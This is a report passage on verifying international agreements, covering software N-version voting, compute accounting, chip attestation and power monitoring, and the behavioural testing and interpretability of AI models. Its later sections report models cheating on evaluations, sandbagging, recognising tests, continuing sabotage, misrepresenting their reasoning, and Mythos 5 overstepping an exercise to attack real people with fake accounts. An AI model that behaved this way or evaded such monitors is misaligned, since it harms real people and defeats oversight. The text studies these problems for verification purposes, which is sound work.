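*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a direct test of this idea. Twenty-seven students, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 randomly generated tests, so that the tests wouldn't filter out shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson then ran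 all 27 programs on the same million cases and compared their answers with those of a thoroughly checked reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that if failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on only about 127 cases.

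The shared mistakes often involved geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second possibility. The shared mistakes involved programs from both universities, so using programmers from different universities didn't prevent them.

Voting was still worthwhile in Knight and Leveson's data. A single version failed on average about 700 times in a million cases. Groups of three voting versions, which fail whenever at least two members do, averaged about 37 failures across all possible groups. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, that average would have been about one. Voting therefore made the programs roughly 19 times more reliable, compared with more than 600 times under independence.

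This improvement is also only an average. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticised the experiment. They argued that the programs were too small, that 200 tests were too few and that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the students had already tested their own programs and that the 200 tests were only an entry check. They also noted that a NASA-led group, which included John Kelly, one of the critics, had analysed 20 programs from four universities and reached the same conclusion.

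The objection about size is stronger, since the result comes from small programs written by students. Knight and Leveson said that their result might not extend to other applications. They rejected the independence assumption only for the problem they studied, and they did not reject N-version programming as a whole.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Given the original specification, the systems produced 48 working versions in three programming languages. Two or more versions failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected under independence. Many versions made the same geometrical mistake, which appeared in all three languages. Voting in groups of three reduced average failures from 387 to 131. The worst single version failed 10,469 times and the worst group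 419 times, so voting removed isolated failures much better than shared ones.

### Why independent work can produce shared failures

The simplest explanation is that some cases are harder than others for everyone. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee modeled this mathematically in 1985, and their model also applies to detection methods.

Suppose half of all hidden tests are large and half are small, and each of two methods detects 90% of the large tests and 10% of the small ones. Together they miss 1% of the large tests and 81% of the small ones, or 41% of all tests. Each method alone misses half of all tests, so multiplying their overall miss rates would give only 25%.

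For any one test in this example, the methods are independent. The trouble is that nobody knows beforehand which kind of test it will be. If one method misses a test, the test was probably small, so the other method probably missed it too. Eckhardt and Lee's general result is:

P(both miss) = (average chance of missing)² + variance of that chance

The variance measures how much the difficulty differs from case to case. In the example it is 0.16, and adding that to 0.25 gives 0.41. The variance can't be negative, so in this model varying difficulty always makes a pair of methods worse than the simple product suggests.

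Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later extended the model to versions that teams build in deliberately different ways. Each method has its own pattern of hard and easy cases. The variance is replaced by a covariance, which measures how closely the two patterns match and, unlike a variance, can be negative. If the cases that are hard for one method are easy for the other, both methods fail on the same case less often than they would if their failures were independent.

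This is the best theoretical argument for combining methods based on different physics. The tests that are hard to detect with seismometers are not the same ones that are hard to detect with xenon detectors, as North Korea's 2009 test showed. But very small tests are hard to detect with either, which pushes the covariance back up. Nobody has enough data on hidden tests to say which effect is larger.

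### How much detection does deterrence need?

Suppose a state gains d if it gets away with a violation and loses b if it is caught, compared with keeping the agreement. With a detection chance of p, its expected result from cheating is (1 − p)d − pb. Avenhaus shows that the state does better to comply when this is negative, which means:

p > d / (b + d)

If a state would gain as much from undetected cheating as it would lose by being caught, the probability of detection has to exceed 50% to deter it. If the gain is four times the loss, the probability has to exceed 80%. The three invented methods together have a 96.5% chance of detecting cheating, which would deter a state unless the gain was at least about 28 times the loss. If the strongest method were defeated, a gain of about twice the loss would make cheating worthwhile.

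The loss occurs only if other governments respond. If a state expects no punishment, b is zero and the formula requires detection to be certain. The estimates of b and d are also guesses about what a government wants, so the formula is more useful for showing which factors matter than for setting a target.

False alarms weaken deterrence. If false accusations are common and harmful to the accused state, complying becomes less attractive, so deterring a violation requires a higher chance of detection. False alarms also give the inspector a reason to stop inspecting a state that is certain to comply, since inspections would produce nothing else. But if inspections stop, the state can cheat safely. In Avenhaus's model, the inspector avoids this problem by committing publicly and credibly to inspect at a suitable false-alarm rate. A permanent monitoring network is one way to make that commitment.

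The more times a state has to violate a treaty, the more likely it is to be caught. If each violation has an independent detection chance of p, the chance of getting away with n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 10% detection chance per test, a state that needs ten tests would be caught at least once about 65% of the time. Suppose the gain from going undetected is four times the loss from being caught, and comes only after the tenth test. Deterring the state then takes a detection chance of only about 15% per test, compared with 80% if one test is enough.

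That calculation assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of being detected. If the first test went undetected because of a lasting blind spot, the next nine probably will too, so repetition adds much less risk. The violator may struggle to tell whether it has found a blind spot or just been lucky, because governments don't announce everything their own satellites and sensors detect.

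## What can computing records and hardware attestation show about AI training?

A secret training run would occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Harack and colleagues argue that states can control chips more easily than data and algorithms, the other two ingredients of AI, because chips are physical objects. Each chip can also do only a limited number of operations in a day. Compute accounting uses these facts to test whether a developer's records are complete, and hardware attestation adds signed evidence from the chips.

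### Estimating the size of a training run

A common estimate of the computing needed to train a language model is:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the model's weights), and D is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) the model processes during training. For each token, the computer first runs the model forwards to make a prediction, which takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. It then works backwards to calculate how to adjust the parameters. The backward step takes about twice as many operations as the forward step, according to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026). That makes 2 + 4 = 6 operations per parameter per token.

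Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the developer has 10,000 chips and each sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, training takes 4.5 million seconds, or about 52 days. That speed per chip is realistic, since in *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) reached about 40% of a nominal 10¹⁵ operations per second on NVIDIA's H100 chips using ordinary training software.

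The formula is only approximate. Speeds published by Donaghy and colleagues imply about seven operations per parameter per token for their own small model, probably because the formula leaves out some of the computation that relates tokens to one another. Some large models use only part of their parameters for each token, so for them N should count only that part. The estimate is accurate enough to show whether a declaration is plausible, but not to settle a dispute over a run close to a limit.

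Governments already base legal thresholds on training compute. From October 2023 until its repeal in January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A 2025 California law uses 10²⁶ operations in its definition of the most advanced models. The example run would be above the European threshold and well below the American ones. These rules rely largely on what developers report.

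### Making the records add up

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how a verifier could check for forbidden training runs. The verifier first establishes which chips exist and where they are. The operator of each data centre then keeps a register of what its chips have done, and the verifier checks the entries. Finally, the operator shows that the unexplained chip time is too little for a forbidden training run.

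Over a year, the 10,000 chips in the example provide 3.65 million chip-days. The declared run uses about 520,000 of them. A hidden run of 10²⁵ operations would need about 290,000, or 8% of the total. To rule out a hidden run of that size, the verifier therefore has to account for more than 92% of the year's chip time, including time when chips were idle. If the operator owned 100,000 chips, the verifier would have to account for more than 99%, so the same limit becomes harder to verify as data centres grow.

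For the first step, Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. They think tracking chips from the factory onwards is more promising than searching for secret data centres. Chips could also report their location remotely by answering signed messages from servers in known places. If a reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres from the server, because no signal travels faster than light. This works only if nobody extracts the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies.

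In May 2025, members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, a bill to require some form of location check on advanced AI chips sold abroad. It was meant to stop smuggling, which is a narrower task than verifying an AI agreement. As Rahman and Tajdari point out, a regulator needs to know what chips are being used for as well as where they are.

### Re-running part of the training

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) presents the most influential proposal for checking what chips have done (Chinchilla was a large language model). In this design, the chip's firmware, the basic software that controls it, occasionally copies the part of the model in the chip's memory and records a hash of that copy, a short code that works like a fingerprint. The developer keeps a training transcript containing the training data, the settings and a series of checkpoints (intermediate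 versions of the model).

When an inspector finds a hash on a chip, the developer must produce the transcript of the training run it came from. The verifier then re-runs selected parts of the training to check whether each part leads from one checkpoint to the next. Re-running everything would take as much computation as the original training.

A large training run uses many chips, and an inspector needs to find only one of them to detect it. Shavit considers a developer with 100,000 H100s who spreads a forbidden run of about 10²⁵ operations over a year. The run would occupy about 314 chips working at full speed. If each chip records a hash every ten days on average, a randomly chosen chip has about a 0.3% chance of revealing the run. Inspecting 771 chips a year gives a 90% chance of catching it, because 1 − 0.997⁷⁷¹ ≈ 0.90. The same chance of catching a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020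 model, would require about 24,000 inspections a year.

Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could check 10 million chips worldwide for training runs of 10²⁵ operations, compared with the roughly 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. His estimate assumes that the chips have the logging firmware and that the verifier knows about all of them. When he wrote, companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features. He also had no reliable way to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt.

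Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tested ways of checking training transcripts on small language models of up to about a billion parameters. They found that a model temporarily does better on text it has just trained on than on similar text it has never seen. If a checkpoint shows no such improvement on the text that the developer says came just before it, the transcript is suspect. Their new tests can use as little as 1.3% of the original training compute.

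The tests can miss small amounts of undeclared data. This matters if an agreement bans particular training data, but much less if it limits compute, because a little extra data adds almost nothing to the total compute. A more serious gap is that the method of Choi and colleagues doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which developers now rely on heavily. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the results of its own attempts, so the training data don't exist in advance. The developer also has to show the verifier its data, code and weights, which are among its most valuable secrets.

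Re-running the training on different hardware can produce slightly different weights, even if the developer reported the original run honestly. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. The verifier therefore has to tolerate small differences, and a wider tolerance reduces false alarms but makes violations easier to miss.

Donaghy and colleagues removed this problem by fixing the order of every calculation. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, and anyone can repeat any training step on quite different hardware and get exactly the same result. The training took about five times as much computing time as with ordinary optimised software. At that ratio, the 52-day run in the example would take about 260 days.

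Even when training steps can be re-run exactly, auditors have to decide how many to check. The Open-1B run had roughly 85,000 steps. If 1% of them were false, re-running 300 at random would catch at least one about 95% of the time. If only one were false, the chance of catching it would be about 0.4%. Donaghy and colleagues want many independent auditors to cover the whole run between them, because a few undisclosed pieces of data can be enough to give a model a hidden behaviour. A random sample would usually be enough to check compliance with a compute limit.

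*ReplayAudit* (2026) applies partial re-running to fine-tuning (the further training of an existing model) that a customer pays another company to do. Sensor readings from the chips help determine which parts to re-run.

### Measuring power and network traffic

A transcript can't reveal a run the developer never declared, but undeclared work still uses electricity. During large-scale training, chips typically alternate between calculating, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging results, which takes less. The cycle repeats about once a second. Power use is less regular when chips are answering users' questions.

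In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) noted that no published study gave false-positive rates for detecting training from power use. Several research teams have since published test results. Rahman and Tajdari used power, temperature and activity readings from sensors built into nine types of GPU, the kind of chip most developers use for AI. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, instead attached a probe to the power cables of a single NVIDIA H200. Both teams trained software to recognise AI training.

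*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used the same kind of probe and GPU but needed no examples of training. It recorded the chip's supply current during permitted work, then flagged anything that looked different. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looked for the once-a-second rhythm in the simulated power use of a whole data centre.

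| Study | Ordinary training | False alarms | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% accuracy | 3.1% | 43–87% accuracy in the hardest cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% accuracy | included in the accuracy figure | 48–88% detected in the hardest case, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson | at least 99.9% of five-second windows | one alarm in 8.8 hours | all 188 hidden episodes |
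| Kimpson and colleagues (simulated) | at least 96% of runs | 1% | at least 87% of runs over a day, with 0.1% false alarms |

Only the first row depends on the assumption that some protected hardware stops the operator from falsifying the sensor readings. Rahman and Tajdari need this assumption because built-in sensors report through software that the operator controls. A verifier's own probe doesn't rely on that software, so an operator can mislead it only by changing the computing itself. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by 28% to 69%. In the data-centre simulation, a developer using the most effective disguise would need roughly two to four times as much compute to train an equally good model. Power measurements can therefore help even when they miss some runs, because hiding training from them increases the compute it needs.

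None of these tests closely resembles a real inspection. Both probe studies used one GPU, and the data-centre study used no measured data. False alarms would also matter more at scale, since 10,000 chips that each raised one every 8.8 hours would give a verifier about 27,000 a day. That rate is very uncertain, as it comes from a single alarm. A verifier could also choose to respond only when many chips raised alarms together, because a large training run needs thousands of chips. Kimpson also found that his method depends on a complete, uncorrupted recording of the permitted work. An incomplete recording caused constant false alarms, which a verifier would notice, but a corrupt one could make the method miss training without any warning.

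Compute accounting requires measuring how much computing took place, which is harder than recognising training. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) point out in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that the energy used per operation varies, so one power reading fits many amounts of computing. In tests on NVIDIA's older A100 chips, a power reading and a check on the type of arithmetic in the declared work could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's capacity. (The figure can exceed 1 because chips do some types of arithmetic faster than others.) Further checks and assumptions reduced this figure to 0.059, but verifiers can't yet carry out some of those checks.

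Even a 5.9% gap is large in a big data centre. If the same share applied to the 10,000 chips in the example, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, it could hide about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations a year, slightly more than the entire declared run. Power readings can therefore support the accounts, but they can't replace checks on what the chips were doing.

Network traffic is another possible source of evidence, because chips that train a model together must exchange large amounts of data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes devices that would intercept this data and check it against the declared work. Researchers still have to develop these devices and the software to analyse the data collected.

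Scher and Thiergart suggest the simpler measure of limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast internal links but only a slow link to the outside. It could still send text to users, but it couldn't efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the developer's code.

### How attestation works

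Many of these checks would be easier if the verifier could trust information that comes from the chip. Hardware attestation provides some of that trust, in four steps:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a private key, a secret number that the chip uses to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but can't forge one.
2. As the machine starts up, it calculates hashes of its firmware and other basic software. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
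3. The verifier sends a random number, and the chip signs a report that contains the measurements and that number. The random number shows that the report isn't an old one.
4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements with a list of approved values.

The main technical standard, the IETF's *RFC 9334*, separates the verifier from the "relying party", which decides what to do with the result. A bank's computer, for example, might refuse a transaction with a machine that isn't in a known good state. Under a treaty, an international agency could be the verifier and governments the relying parties, much as the CTBTO's staff process test-ban data and states make the judgement.

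Today's attestation reports contain fairly basic facts. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the driver and firmware versions, whether the measurements match the reference values, and whether the random number is correct. The reports in Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* cover the start-up process and the hardware and firmware configuration.

A valid attestation report shows that a device with a genuine key had approved software when it was measured. It doesn't show how many operations the chip has done, whether it was training a model or running one, whether the work was part of a declared run, or whether a model is safe. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) similarly argues that knowing an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on a user's behalf) runs on verified hardware is not enough to govern it.

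Attestation would be more useful for compute accounting if the approved firmware also kept a log of the chip's work, as in Shavit's proposal. The verifier could then trust the log because it could trust the firmware. Attestation could also help with testing a finished model if the report included a hash of the weights, which could show that the model under test was the one the developer had trained or released.

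### What exists and what doesn't

Companies already sell attestation as part of confidential computing, which protects a customer's data during processing. Alibaba Cloud, the Chinese provider, offers signed reports on GPU hardware and firmware. Intel's service can check up to eight NVIDIA GPUs in one request, but Intel recommends checking the main processor as well, because attesting the GPU alone doesn't provide complete protection. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that NVIDIA's GPU protection works only together with protection in the main processor. A machine can also use the attestation result to decide whether a GPU may start work, though NVIDIA's system doesn't do this automatically.

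These products are designed to protect a cloud customer from a company that owns the computer but has little reason to attack it. A treaty verifier, however, would have to trust a computer owned by the state it suspects. That state could keep the machine for years and bring in experts to tamper with it.

Researchers have published attacks that break the protections of some trusted-hardware designs. Manufacturers have fixed some weaknesses. For attacks that require physical access, they have generally replied that they don't promise their products will withstand them. That answer is reasonable for many cloud customers, but much less so for a verifier. Shavit accepted that an owner with unlimited physical access could defeat a chip's attestation, so his plan includes random inspections for signs of tampering.

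Hardware made specifically for verification is less advanced. One proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), would put a secure processor next to the AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could save copies of the chip's memory or control which other chips it communicates with. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

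Progress since then has been limited. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) found in April that full governance functions were not yet available on most chips. In November, Kimpson and colleagues wrote that attested monitoring firmware and tamper-resistant ways to read a chip's sensors still didn't exist. External power probes, which require no changes to the chip, have advanced further, and researchers have tested them on working GPUs. But someone would still have to install them, protect them and show that they work across a whole data centre.

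### Is training compute still a good guide to capability?

Even perfect records would show only how much computing power a developer used. States care about this amount mainly because models trained with more computing power have tended to be more capable, but that relationship is weakening.

One reason is that algorithms improve. Suppose better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of ability every year. After three years, a developer could match the example model with about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, well below the European threshold. States could lower the threshold, but they would then have to look for smaller runs, and under Shavit's plan a run one-eighth the size takes about eight times as many inspections to catch. Harack and colleagues assume that algorithms will improve quickly and that developers will be able to split training between distant sites with little loss of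 efficiency. If so, a verifier would have to monitor small data centres as well as large ones.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one, also weakens the link, because the small model gains some of the larger one's abilities. Suppose the 200-billion-parameter model in the example generates a trillion tokens of text, and a 20-billion-parameter model trains on them. Generating the text takes only the forward step, at about two operations per parameter per token, or 4 × 10²³ operations in total. Training the small model takes another 1.2 × 10²³. The two together are about 3% of the operations used to train the large model. A rule could also count the large model's training, but the verifier would then need to know which model generated the text, and that model might belong to someone else.

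Models can also perform better if they do more computing when answering, for example by working through a problem at length, and this does not count as training compute. At two operations per parameter per token, the example model would have to generate 45 trillion tokens to use as much computing as its training did. A popular model might generate that many, but a small group using it for one dangerous purpose would need far fewer. Scher and Thiergart accept that future agreements may have to cover running models, or the later stages of training them.

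These objections are stronger against a fixed compute limit than against compute accounting. Distillation, fine-tuning and generating long answers all need chips, so a good register of chip use would record them even if no threshold applied. A verifier could also use the register to learn which large models exist. Baker and colleagues consider much of the verification problem to be the same whatever the rule, because the verifier has to identify the models, data and code that a developer used so that someone can test them. They add that even a fully verified limit may not address the danger that led states to agree on it. Someone has to examine the model to find out whether it does.

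## What can behavioural testing and interpretability show about a model?

A verifier can examine a finished model by giving it tasks and judging the results (behavioural testing) or by studying the numbers it calculates while doing them (interpretability). Governments already test new models' behaviour before release. Interpretability is less developed, but it can sometimes reveal things that a model's answers don't.

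### How a behavioural test works

A behavioural test starts with a claim precise enough to be shown false. "This model is safe" is too vague, but testers can check the claim "This model can't complete a week-long programming project without help" by giving the model such projects.

The testers then try to draw out the model's full ability, which researchers call elicitation. A model that fails when asked once may succeed with software tools, more time or repeated attempts. Testers may also switch off the safeguards that make it refuse requests, or train it further on similar tasks. Poor elicitation makes the model look less capable than it is.

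From the scored attempts, testers can infer an upper limit on a model's success rate. Suppose a model fails all 100 independent attempts at a task. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 100 failures is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 3%. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 3%.

That limit may not be low enough. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts would usually fail all 100 test attempts, but someone who ran it 1,000 times would have a 63% chance of at least one success. The limit also applies only to the tasks and elicitation methods the testers used.

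### Why absence is harder to prove than presence

One genuine success shows that a model has an ability, but to show that it lacks one, testers have to argue that nobody could have got it to succeed by trying harder or differently.

In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, couldn't find an upper limit on the abilities of Claude Mythos 5, a model from the US company Anthropic. METR (2026) gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved, and METR needed harder tasks to set a limit. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on trends in earlier models and on information from Anthropic.

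Three months later, METR (2026) assessed the next version, Mythos 5.1, relying mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR's own tests played only a supporting part. METR had access to the model for ten business days, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary. This arrangement can work between a company and an evaluator it has chosen, but a treaty verifier couldn't depend so heavily on the party under suspicion.

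MIRI, the research institute where Scher and Thiergart work, writes in its *Summary* of their study that AI abilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them in 2026. MIRI wants governments to halt the development of more powerful AI, but METR's difficulty supports this claim. Safety margins are a partial answer. According to Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests models for deception, the European Union's Code of Practice requires developers to include such margins when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. It also requires them to reduce the chance that a model deliberately underperforms during a test, which researchers call sandbagging.

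Successful results can also mislead, because a model may appear to complete a difficult task when it has exploited a flaw in the test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found cheating in all of its tests of ability (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). Testers therefore have to check how a model succeeded before they count the success.

### Where government testers differ

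UK AISI studied more than 30 advanced AI systems in roughly its first two years. Some of its tests measure what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. One tested whether Claude models would continue sabotage that was already under way. Mythos Preview, a forerunner of Mythos 5, did so about twice as often as the older Opus 4.6. It was also more likely to misrepresent its own written reasoning in its answers. Opus 4.7 didn't appear to do either. The institute tested only a limited number of scenarios, so these results are better for comparing the models than for predicting how they behave in everyday use.

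Governments have also tested the same model to compare their testing methods. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as a pilot for an international network of such bodies. A larger exercise in 2025 covered AI agents. Choices such as how a tester hosts the model or words the questions can change the score, so two governments in a treaty dispute could get different scores from the same model without either being dishonest, unless they had agreed on these details beforehand.

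UK AISI has since announced British agreements to cooperate on testing with Australia (May 2026) and Germany (June 2026). These countries are friendly and want to share what they learn. Testing a rival's model is much harder unless its weights are public. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation downloaded models made by the Chinese company DeepSeek, ran them on its own computers and reported that they were less capable and less secure than leading American models. The center didn't need China's cooperation for this, but it would have for an unreleased model.

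Two testers can also agree on what a model did but disagree about why. In July 2026 UK AISI gave Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

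Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they compared. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised that they were being tested. An improvement from training should carry over to ordinary use, but one that depends on recognising a test may not.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, being tested. A model may mention this in its answer or written reasoning, or signs of it may appear only in its internal calculations. The forum writer cheema (2026) distinguishes it from evaluation invariance in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An invariant model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test. A test of an aware model is still informative if the model is also invariant, but testers rarely know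 whether it is.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend) in 96% of cases. Awareness of being evaluated isn't limited to one company's models. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it.

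Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is much lower, at 43% of the transcripts from its automated audits. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. As cheema explains, a transcript counted only if it scored at least 6, which meant that signs of awareness in the model's internal calculations were connected to something it chose to do. The British figure includes cases in which the model merely considered the possibility, so the two figures don't conflict. Neither figure measures how much the model's behaviour changed, and cheema criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of that.

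Suppose testers see no bad behaviour in 1,000 runs. Normally they could be 95% confident that the rate of bad behaviour is below about 0.3%. But if the model considered that it might be in a test in 96% of the runs, only 40 runs show how it behaves when it doesn't consider this. Using those 40 alone raises the limit to about 7%. Ignoring the other 960 is probably too pessimistic, since the model can consider the possibility without believing it, but the higher limit shows how much the estimate depends on whether the model behaves the same in both cases.

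In January 2026, Apollo Research examined two early versions of Opus 4.6 and found no flagrant misbehaviour. But the model's output included so many comments about possibly being under test that Apollo didn't think its results were much evidence either way, according to the official model documentation that Ivanov quotes in a forum post.

Testers can make their tests more realistic. UK AISI adapted Petri, Anthropic's open-source testing software, to simulate a programming agent at work inside an AI company, and models much less often considered that they might be in a test. The institute also fed summaries of its staff's real programming tasks into the simulation, which helped it distinguish suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the simulated environment.

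A model's stated belief that a situation is fake can also be a poor excuse for harmful behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the July incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise, but its reasons for thinking so were unsound. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models and recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

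### Looking inside a model

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers called activations, often thousands of them. Activations change with each text, unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed after training. Anyone running the model can record the activations, but they come without labels explaining what they mean.

A **probe** is a simple formula that looks for one chosen property. Researchers collect activations from examples with and without the property, such as honest and dishonest answers, and find the multipliers that best separate the two groups:

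score = m₁x₁ + m₂x₂ + … + mₙxₙ + b

Each x is an activation, each m is its multiplier, and b is a constant. A score above a chosen threshold raises an alarm. For example, if there are two activations, the multipliers are 2 and −1, and b is −1, then activations of 3 and 1 give a score of 4, while activations of 1 and 2 give a score of −1.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested probes on a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters. When they set the threshold to give false alarms on 1% of ordinary conversations, the probes caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive answers in their test sets. They still thought this wasn't good enough for a robust defence against deception.

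False alarms are one reason to agree with them. If one answer in 10,000 were deceptive, a million answers would contain 100 deceptive ones. The probe would catch about 97 of these but also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 100 would be real. A probe may also have learned to detect something that merely accompanied dishonesty in its training examples, such as a style of writing.

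A **sparse autoencoder** doesn't need labelled examples. It is a small neural network that converts the activations into a much longer list of numbers, called features, and then tries to rebuild the activations from them. Training minimises:

(rebuilding error)² + λ × (sum of the sizes of all features)

The second term pushes most features to zero, so each text activates only a few. The constant λ sets the strength of this push. Researchers label each feature, for example "suspects a test", by looking at which texts activate it. The label is an interpretation and can be wrong. Rebuilding the activations also loses some information, so an important property may be missing from the features.

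In **steering**, researchers add a multiple of a pattern v to the model's activations x while it is running, giving x + αv. A positive α strengthens the pattern and a negative one weakens it. If the model then behaves differently, the pattern probably affects its behaviour rather than just accompanying it.

Anthropic combined behavioural testing and interpretability when it examined Mythos Preview. In about 29% of its main behavioural tests, internal signals suggested that the model recognised it was being tested, although its written reasoning didn't mention a test. When Anthropic weakened the internal patterns linked to this recognition, the model became somewhat more willing to cooperate with misuse and slightly more deceptive, according to a blog post by akulakov.

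Here, internal methods revealed the unspoken 29%, which behavioural testing alone would have missed. The steering result suggests that Mythos Preview was not fully invariant, although weakening one pattern may also have disturbed other parts of the model.

### Searching for a planted objective

To test such methods, researchers need a model with a hidden problem and investigators who don't know what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues arranged both for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025).

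Developers often use a reward model, a separate system that scores a model's answers during training. Marks and colleagues taught a language model about a set of supposed biases in reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of those biases. The model went on to exploit others too, which suggested that it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

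Four teams had three days to work out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only ask the model questions, did not.

This result is limited evidence for internal methods, because the three successful teams used sparse autoencoders but also searched the training data, which contained descriptions of the biases. The experiment shows that more access helped, but not how much of the benefit came from interpretability. Four teams is also a very small sample.

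Anthropic later gave the same model to an AI agent that investigates on its own. The agent identified the objective in 13% of its attempts, or 42% when another agent pooled the findings of many attempts.

*AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri and colleagues, allows a better comparison of methods. It consists of 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it when asked. An AI investigator examined them with different sets of tools. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that needed only the models' answers. Some tools that worked well alone helped little when the investigator had to decide how to use them.

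*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) addresses the harder problem of finding models that hide an ability. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. A second team tested the models' answers, examined their internals and trained them further, but couldn't reliably tell the underperforming models from ordinary ones. Further training was the most promising approach because it could bring out the hidden ability. But it can also improve an ordinary model, so a higher score afterwards doesn't prove that the model was hiding an ability.

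All of these experiments use problems that researchers planted, because that is the only way to know the right answer. A problem that arises in ordinary training may look different inside the model. The investigators also knew there was a problem to find. In a real inspection, they might have to decide when to stop looking without knowing whether there is one.

### How METR weighed Anthropic's evidence

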